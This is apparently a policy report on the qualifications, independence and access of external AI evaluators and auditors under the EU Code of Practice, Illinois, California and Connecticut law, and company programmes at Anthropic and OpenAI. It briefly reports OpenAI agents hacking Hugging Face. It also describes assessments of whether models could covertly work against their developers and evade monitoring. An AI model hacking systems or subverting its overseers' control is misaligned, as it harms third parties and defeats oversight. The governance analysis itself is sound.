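The European Commission's Code requires independent external evaluators to test the model as well, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. The other exception is for a company that fails to appoint any qualified evaluators after an adequate search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company may then go ahead, but must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

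An evaluator is qualified if it has significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and proper information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. For evaluation teams in general, the Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
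- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new

Credentials are easier to check than competence. Someone with a PhD in virology may never have tested a language model, which is presumably why the Code calls for teams that combine technical and subject expertise. The Code does not require accreditation and leaves the company to decide whether an evaluator qualifies.

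Under the Code, an evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. A firm that earns 5% of its income from the company would probably meet the financial condition and one that earns 90% probably would not, but the Code sets no threshold.

The Code is stronger on evaluators' working conditions. Companies must give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also allow enough time; under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. After release, companies must give some independent evaluators free access for further research. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings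 for more than 30 business days.

### The AI Office's workshop on qualifications

In June 2026 the AI Office began work on these definitions. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively on 15 July, about what independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have when a developer hires them under the Code. The office planned to use the experts' views to develop requirements.

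It selected participants for their experience in running high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models, their record of influential work on governing such evaluations, or both. Members of its Network of Evaluators who focused on the topic only had to mention their membership. The network grew out of earlier workshops, including one in December 2024 that more than 70 organisations attended, according to the European Commission. These criteria brought in people with relevant expertise, but some of them probably sell evaluations, and established firms could gain from requirements that newcomers can't meet. The Commission appears not to have published any result.

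The call excluded two groups of experts whom the Act treats separately. The scientific panel under Article 68 advises the AI Office and can warn it about systemic risks. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

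| | Outside evaluators under the Code | Scientific panel | Experts under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The developer | The Commission | The Commission |
| What they do | Test the model for the developer's risk assessment | Advise and warn the AI Office | Test the model for the Commission |
| Whom they must be independent of | That developer | Any AI provider | Any AI provider |

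An evaluator who works for Google could therefore count as independent when testing an OpenAI model under the Code, but could not sit on the panel.

This difference matters in practice because of the Commission's powers. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the AI Office doubts an evaluation, it no longer has to rely on the developer's choice of evaluator, though it needs staff who can recognise a doubtful result. The amending regulation requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but leaves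 the amount to the budget process.

### When a duty comes before the means to meet it

Without the postponement, a hiring company would have had to meet Articles 9 to 15 from August 2026 according to its own interpretation and then certify its own work. Biometric companies would have been worse off because, with no standards to apply, they would have needed notified bodies, and the national systems for designating those bodies were also late. The Commission argued, and lawmakers accepted in the European Union's regulation, that these delays put the rules' effective start at risk and raised costs too much to justify the original date.

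The regulation also tries to increase the supply of assessors. Notified bodies already approved for products such as medical devices may assess AI in those products for 18 months if their existing approval covered certain requirements that the AI Act sets for notified bodies, including independence. They must apply for approval under the Act by 28 January 2028. The product rules start about six months later, which gives national authorities time to process applications made close to the deadline.

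Industry groups wanted enforcement to wait for the standards. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group quoted by IAPP, argued that companies deserved "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves, since the Commission had missed its deadline for guidance. The argument is fair when companies must guess what a regulator will accept, but it is a weaker reason to delay duties that need no agreed test, such as keeping technical documentation. The postponement covers these duties too, so authorities will have less evidence about how companies test their systems while the committee is still choosing methods.

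Civil society groups have paid more attention to who writes the standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, helped draft EN 18286 and, in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), welcomes it as a stronger safeguard against unfair or misleading AI. Another organisation went to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, to question the transparency of the standards bodies and the range of experts on JTC 21. Extra time helps with this problem only if the committee uses it to bring in other people, and the fast track relies on small groups of experts already involved.

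The duty to use outside evaluators for general-purpose models took effect almost a year before the AI Office asked experts what should qualify an evaluator. Before clearer requirements were available, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the Code's rules on evaluators with the outside testing of models from eight companies. The Commission made an exception for developers whose search for an evaluator fails, which keeps the duty in force without blocking a release when no evaluator is available. However, the developer decides how much the missing evaluation matters, at a time when it wants to release the model. Once it has judged the risk acceptable and reported to the AI Office, it can normally use that model as the reference for a "similarly safe" successor. A failed search in one year could therefore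 excuse later models from outside evaluation as well.

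## State laws on who may audit AI in the United States

Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on private AI auditors in 2026, and Virginia ordered a study. Illinois requires the largest developers to be audited but leaves them to find a competent auditor. California regulates the auditors but does not require any company to hire one. Connecticut plans a small trial in which private bodies propose safety criteria and the state chooses which bodies to approve.

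### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computation would not need an audit.

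The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon capable of killing more than 50 people. The company decides what to commit to in its framework, including which test results would count as a warning, so it can meet its commitments by choosing a weak test and running it on schedule.

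Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Auditing the whole section therefore seems to require asking whether the company's published conclusions were a reasonable interpretation of its test results. But the Act does not list this question separately among the contents of the audit report, so an auditor who prefers to check only documents and procedures might never raise it.

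The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result. The Act has no specific rule against auditors reviewing systems they helped design, or against staff auditing a company they recently left, though a court might decide that such an audit was not independent.

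No public body approves, lists or can disqualify auditors. The company judges whether its auditor is competent, and the state can object only afterwards. If a company fails to have the required audit, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General could also argue that an incompetent audit does not meet the requirement. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty would be about 0.2% of that revenue.

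The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect real secrets, such as details of a model's weaknesses, but they would also hamper the kind of close reading that led reviewers to cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act entitles state officials only to the redacted version.

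### California: registration for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who carry out certain AI audits, and SB 813 creates an optional, more demanding status for some of them. According to Mondaq (2026), neither law requires a company to obtain an audit to do business in the state.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The rule applies to auditors who work on behalf of a third party, so a company's own testers need not register. An outside evaluator probably need not register either if they test a model's chemistry knowledge without assessing controls that state law requires.

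To register, auditors supply their business details, the California laws under which they audit, a description of their services of up to 500 words, and any relevant certifications or accreditations. They also submit a standard operating procedure, which must refer to any standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods.

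Registration records auditors' credentials but does not test their competence. The law sets no examination or minimum qualification, and it does not provide for the agency to review an auditor's methods before issuing a registration number. An auditor with no certificates can leave that part of the registration blank, and one who makes no claims about validity does not have to justify any. The public registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

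Once an audit starts, the people assigned to it must collectively have the knowledge and skills it requires, including any specialised expertise. They must also follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The agency may adopt further standards of competence, so California could later add a real test. If the agency receives a report of a violation, it may investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. Before removal, it must give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

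This arrangement's weakness is that it depends on someone noticing a bad audit. The law requires auditors to give their report to the audited company but does not require them to publish it or send it to the agency. A company that has received an undeserved good report has little reason to complain. The auditor's employees may know that an audit was bad, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report violations. In New York City, most of the state's test complaints never reached the right department, which suggests that relying on complaints will catch only some of the problems.

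California's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not evaluate systems they materially helped to design or run. They may not assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant position at the audited company in the past 12 months, and individuals may not negotiate for a job there while working on the audit. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped that restriction.

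The scheme's fees may also affect who can afford to audit. In 2025 the agency estimated that running an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily absorb that, but a five-person laboratory that specialises in testing models might not be able to. The law caps total fees at the reasonable cost of the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it, so the legislature could subsidise the registry.

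### California's voluntary tier

SB 813 lets the same agency designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO has demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they have staff with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions free of the audited company's control. This is much closer to a test of competence than registration is, because officials examine applicants before granting the status.

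The agency has yet to write most of the criteria. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and consider existing standards. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation for failures such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation, although Connecticut's legislature had already passed its own scheme for such organizations.

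The legal benefit of an audit shrank as the bill moved through the legislature, according to the summaries of successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The original version would have given a certified developer sued for injury or property damage a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case.

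According to Mondaq, the meaning of that phrase is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the company, because the law makes the fact that it took place relevant whatever it found. A plaintiff could then point out that the auditor had warned of the fault that caused the harm. The original presumption would have given companies a stronger reason to buy audits, but it would also have made a careless audit more damaging, because an injured person would have had to argue against it in court. The weaker version limits that damage but gives companies less reason to volunteer for audits.

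On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both laws. The agency must now publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry. The December date fits better, because the law allows until January 2029 and Mondaq says the order made some deadlines about a year earlier. Unregistered auditors can still work until 2029, because the statute itself sets that date.

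The order also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing IVO staff inside frontier AI companies, having IVOs verify the companies' risk assessments, and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. If IVOs took on that work, their technical skill would matter far more than it does in an optional audit.

### Connecticut: competing definitions of acceptable risk

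Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot with no more than five IVOs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, according to the legislature's research office (OLR, 2026). The legislature created the pilot in SB 5, which set its dates as 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030 (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-15*, 2026). A second law then replaced those provisions. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists this law as Public Act 26-100.

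An applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent. For each risk, it must propose a definition of an acceptable level, measurable indicators, targets for those indicators, and a way to check that models continue to meet the targets. It must also describe its staff's qualifications and its policies on conflicts of interest. One IVO might verify that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, while another sets the limit at 1 in 1,000. The state doesn't set these limits, but it influences them by deciding which applicants to approve.

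The replacement appears to give the IVOs more control. Under SB 5, the department and each organization would have signed an agreement setting minimum standards for verification. According to OLR, each organization sets those standards itself under the new law. If the standards differ, a developer could choose the most lenient of the five.

Connecticut's law has a safeguard that California's does not spell out. Even if an IVO has broken no rules, the commissioner can revoke its approval if a verified model causes the type of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a material flaw in the IVO's methods. This safeguard applies only after someone has been harmed and investigators have traced the harm to those methods.

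A company can use a verification as evidence when a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but only if the case concerns a risk that the state approved the independent verification organization (IVO) to verify. It cannot use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. It also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

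The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. If the IVOs verify 20 models on the first day and each has a 2% chance a year of causing a serious injury, the chance of no injuries by the deadline would be about 60% (0.98²⁵, for 25 model-years). For 20 unverified models with twice the risk, it would be about 36%. An absence of injuries would therefore be weak evidence that verification works. The evaluators will learn more by examining the IVOs' methods, which requires the same skills as judging any other evaluation.

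The table compares the conditions in the three states. Virginia's study adds no requirements to compare.

| | Illinois | California, registered auditors | California, IVOs | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody, under this law | Nobody | Nobody |
| Criteria | The Act's duties and the company's own framework | Controls needed under state law, and industry standards where available | Standards still to be identified, and the applicant's methods | Risk levels and metrics proposed by the applicant |
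| Competence | Experience of hiring frontier safety experts | No test at registration, then a duty for each audit | Reviewed before designation | Reviewed before approval |
| Who approves auditors | The company | The agency, without a test | The agency | The commissioner |
| Who removes them | Nobody | The agency, with a separate route for accountants | The agency | The commissioner |
| Legal benefit of an audit | Avoids a penalty | Evidence in court if the audit follows an identified standard | The same | Evidence in some private lawsuits |

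### One accounting firm under two laws

Suppose an invented accounting firm, Tallow & Reed, has 200 licensed accountants and nobody who has tested an AI model. A large frontier developer hires it to check whether the developer followed its own safety framework. In the framework, the developer promised to test each new model's chemistry knowledge and to delay release if the model matched practising chemists, who score 65%. The latest model scored 60% on 50 questions, and the developer released it.

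The firm's accountants competently confirm that the test took place before release, that the records match the reported score, and that the right executive signed the decision. But nobody at the firm knows that a 50-question test can have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, or asks whether the model's safeguards were on during the test. The accountants correctly report that the developer followed its framework, but the public may take this as confirmation that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

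In California, Tallow & Reed can register by filling in a form. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically meet the state law's independence and competence requirements for assurance work. Those rules, written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, also require competence, so the firm could breach them by accepting work it does not understand. If the agency concludes that the firm has broken the law, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates. The board may have no more experience with AI than the firm does.

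Under the accountants' provision, accountants also automatically satisfy any additional competence standards the agency adopts. If the agency noticed weak technical work and wrote a stricter rule, the rule would bind a specialist testing laboratory but apparently not an accounting firm like Tallow & Reed, as long as the firm followed its own profession's standards. Legislators had a sensible reason to avoid regulating accountants twice, since the profession already enforces strict rules on independence, but following those rules doesn't show that an accountant can recognise a poor benchmark.

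The firm would probably struggle to become an IVO, because the agency has to consider its technical expertise first. The firm could improve its chances by bringing in specialists, since SB 813 counts people an applicant engages as well as those it employs.

Illinois has no special provision for accountants, and Tallow & Reed would not qualify today because it has no experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. If it hired two such experts as consultants for another project, it could argue that it now had that experience. The Act does not expressly require those experts to work on the audit. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, so a reader could discover that none of them had the relevant background, but only after the audit was over.

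A laboratory that is strong in machine learning but weak in accounting would have the opposite problem. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. Researchers who can find a flaw in the chemistry test may never have done this work. Illinois and California both allow a mixed team, which is the obvious solution, but only California's competence rule expressly applies to the people working on the particular audit.

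### When the audited company chooses and pays

The Illinois law, California's IVO rules and New York City's bias audit law all allow the audited company to pay the auditor, and the company normally chooses the auditor too. The Illinois law and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again.

An auditor can have a large financial interest in reporting favourably even when the fee for each audit is fixed and lawful. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report but 50% of the time after a harsh one. If all later reports are favourable, the auditor can expect 9 more audits after a favourable report this year (0.9 ÷ 0.1). After a harsh report, it can expect only 5, because it has a 50% chance of getting the next audit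 and the 9 expected to follow. The harsh report therefore reduces the auditor's expected income by 4 audits' fees, or $8 million.

The company can also influence the audit before it begins. It can read auditors' earlier reports and avoid the demanding auditors, or define the scope to leave out a troublesome test. California's law requires auditors to disclose anything within the agreed scope that they did not assess, but this doesn't cover tests the company kept out of the scope. If the result is still bad, the company can keep it private, since AB 1405 doesn't require publication. Some New York employers reportedly kept their results private after paying for bias audits.

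Auditors paid by the companies they audit still have reasons to be rigorous. An auditor that approves a model shortly before a disaster may lose its other clients, and Illinois requires auditors to sign reports that the public can read in redacted form. But auditors risk their reputations only if someone can recognise a poor report, and few readers of a redacted one could. Company payment also has practical advantages, because audits can go ahead without waiting for public money and the company has a reason to cooperate.

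### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (September 2026) proposed taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Fees from developers that opted in would fund the system and support new auditing firms.

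In the example above, if five accredited firms each had a one-in-five chance of next year's audit whatever they had written, a harsh report would no longer reduce an auditor's expected income. Accreditation would also solve the problem with Tallow & Reed if it tested firms for particular kinds of work. Under a general approval, the accountants might be assigned to judge a chemistry benchmark. The EU's codes for notified bodies, which separate expertise in products from expertise in technologies, are one model.

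The Federation compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, where people do not rely on the manufacturer's word, and with public companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board. The comparison with public companies supports accrediting auditors better than assigning them, because public companies in the United States still choose and pay their own auditors. The memo also overstates the problem in the statement that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies and the vendors they select, because government institutes test a few models too.

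The proposal's main weakness may be that participation is optional. A developer that expects a harsh report can stay out and hire a friendlier firm, so the clearinghouse might mostly attract the companies that need it least. Making participation compulsory would fix this, and the Illinois act offers a possible route. It lets developers comply through a designated federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal law that made the clearinghouse's audits compulsory might qualify, though a voluntary clearinghouse would not.

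Critics could also object that the clearinghouse would move political pressure to a new place. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to partisan influence, yet it places the clearinghouse under direct government oversight. Private firms would do the technical work, which offers some protection, but officials who control accreditation could exclude a firm whose findings they disliked. Relying on industry fees creates a subtler risk, because an opt-in body loses its budget if many members leave.

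The proposal also depends on standards and assessors that may not exist yet. Accreditors need an agreed definition of a good evaluation, and harmonised European standards for most AI risks are still unfinished. If only three firms can judge a frontier model, random assignment will choose from the same three every year, and strict accreditation could leave even fewer. The Federation's plan to fund new firms is a reasonable response, though training assessors takes longer than providing the money.

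Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) recommend a more gradual approach based on California's frontier law, SB 53, in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies verify the claims. They warn that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, but they conclude that California still needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment.

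This approach suits the current state of evaluation science better than national accreditation would, but for now companies still choose their own auditors. A state could reduce this conflict of interest sooner by assigning California-designated IVOs to audit only the few developers that Illinois already covers.

Such a state would still have few independent people to choose from. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. California's 12-month rule would stop a registered auditor from assigning someone who had just left a company to audit the work they did there, but it would not stop the company from hiring the auditor's best people after the audit.

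## Outside assessors at the leading AI companies

Several AI developers already let outsiders examine their models voluntarily, though Illinois will not require audits of the largest developers until 2028. OpenAI has given independent evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before it released GPT-5, outside teams tested abilities such as planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. In 2026 some assessors began working inside the companies, where they can study training records and talk to staff. The companies still choose the assessors and limit what they can see and publish, so readers have to judge those terms along with the findings.

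### What outside assessors are for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how leading developers use outside assessors and sorts their work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The developer in the earlier example, whose model scored 60% on 50 chemistry questions, could bring in an outside assessor for any of these purposes.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own evaluation. To rerun the 50 questions, the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, while reviewing the method requires only documents. A reviewer could point out that exam questions don't measure laboratory skill, or that the margin of error should be 14 points instead of 4, but would miss a bug in the scoring software that shows up only when someone runs the test. The Forum also describes reviews of the whole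 argument, from the test results to the decision to release, in which reviewers look for faulty reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

In robustness work, the assessor tests the same claim by other methods, perhaps by writing new questions or attacking the model's safeguards as a criminal would. This requires much more time with the model, and perhaps a version with little safety training. The Forum says that experts with both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of the subject are still scarce.

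Supplementation adds expertise to the developer's own testing. A toxicologist, for example, might design better questions for the company's staff to use. That could greatly improve the evaluation, but the toxicologist would not be checking the developer's claim. If the company counted the toxicologist among its outside assessors, it would wrongly imply that the toxicologist had checked the claim.

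The Forum advises developers to give assessors only the minimum information necessary. This works for a replication, where everyone knows in advance what the assessor needs, but much less well for a search for unknown problems, because an assessor may not know which records matter before reading them.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article bases its account of the inquiry's weaknesses on the investigators' own statements.

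Three people could not read everything the agents had produced, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

The analysis used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for use of a model, as Stan reported in September. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the investigators spent them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so it had no fee to lose by being critical. It would still struggle to run many inquiries of this size without help from the companies it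 investigates. The investigators also relied on the model to read records they couldn't read themselves, and it might overlook in a related model's records whatever it would overlook in its own. No published evidence shows that this happened, but a model from another company would have been a safer choice.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI and promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information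 or the architecture of the models.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the withheld text. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. In return, the evaluators work behind an information barrier that keeps their findings from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects.

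Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.
- METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing an unfavourable review. A reader who learns only that "outside experts reviewed the report" can't tell what rights those experts had.

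Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss, whereas Anthropic invited METR. But METR can publish without approval, which gives it more freedom than an ordinary consultant has.

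### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with free contact only with approved staff |
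| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

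In the Forum's terms, Transluce's work is confirmation, because Transluce judges evaluations OpenAI has already designed. Goodfire's work is closer to supplementation, although the company also plans to publish what it learns.

Apollo's contract with OpenAI affects what evidence it can publish. Its six-person team will assess four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert control and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

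Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if the logs confirmed it. If no logs existed and OpenAI refused to attest to it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Repeated refusals would still be a useful warning, but they wouldn't tell readers what went wrong.

### The case for limits and the replies

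Anthropic and OpenAI both say they must protect trade secrets and information that could help malicious people. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. In a statement to NPR, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI also cited a lack of standards for embedded evaluations and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

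Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, replied that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said conversations matter because employees tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI says Apollo and the others can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

Secrecy is a strong reason to withhold model architecture from assessors, since any competitor would value it, but a much weaker reason to limit their interviews to a list of approved staff. A confidentiality agreement can cover a conversation with any engineer, listed or not. Having to request an interview with someone off the list also reveals to the company which subject interests the assessor, and an employee can no longer raise a concern quietly once the company knows about the conversation.

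Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed, reportedly over how they shared information with outside safety collaborators, regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They may hold a grievance, but they also saw the arrangements from inside. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. thezvi objects instead that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which an Illinois auditor would have to do.

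### How METR judged Anthropic's account of its own progress

METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The work is a rare case of outsiders seeing both a company's public safety claim and much of the private evidence behind it.

The claim concerned how much AI speeds up the company's own research. If each model greatly helps build the next, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

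METR had examined an earlier version of the argument, in Anthropic's February report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. It published one review of the report as it stood in April and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

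For the new assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees and saw data on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the company's analyses of acceleration and forecasts for future models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. After reading a private version of the August report, METR said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

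Much of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the index's growth as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't cover the risk that the index measures the wrong thing. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent change. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but their estimates deserve less weight because they came from informal polls and interviews, the kind of evidence METR had warned about in its earlier review.

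METR and Anthropic also made different comparisons. METR compared the present with the past, while Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that added help would be 1.2 times the old rate. On this simple calculation, AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is below the threshold. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 2.1. Both results are probably too low, because AI was already helping in the earlier period. Anthropic's sentence about "twice as fast" could therefore have been literally true in August even though the report as a whole gave too mild an impression. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the review and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed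 the threshold already.

### What readers can check

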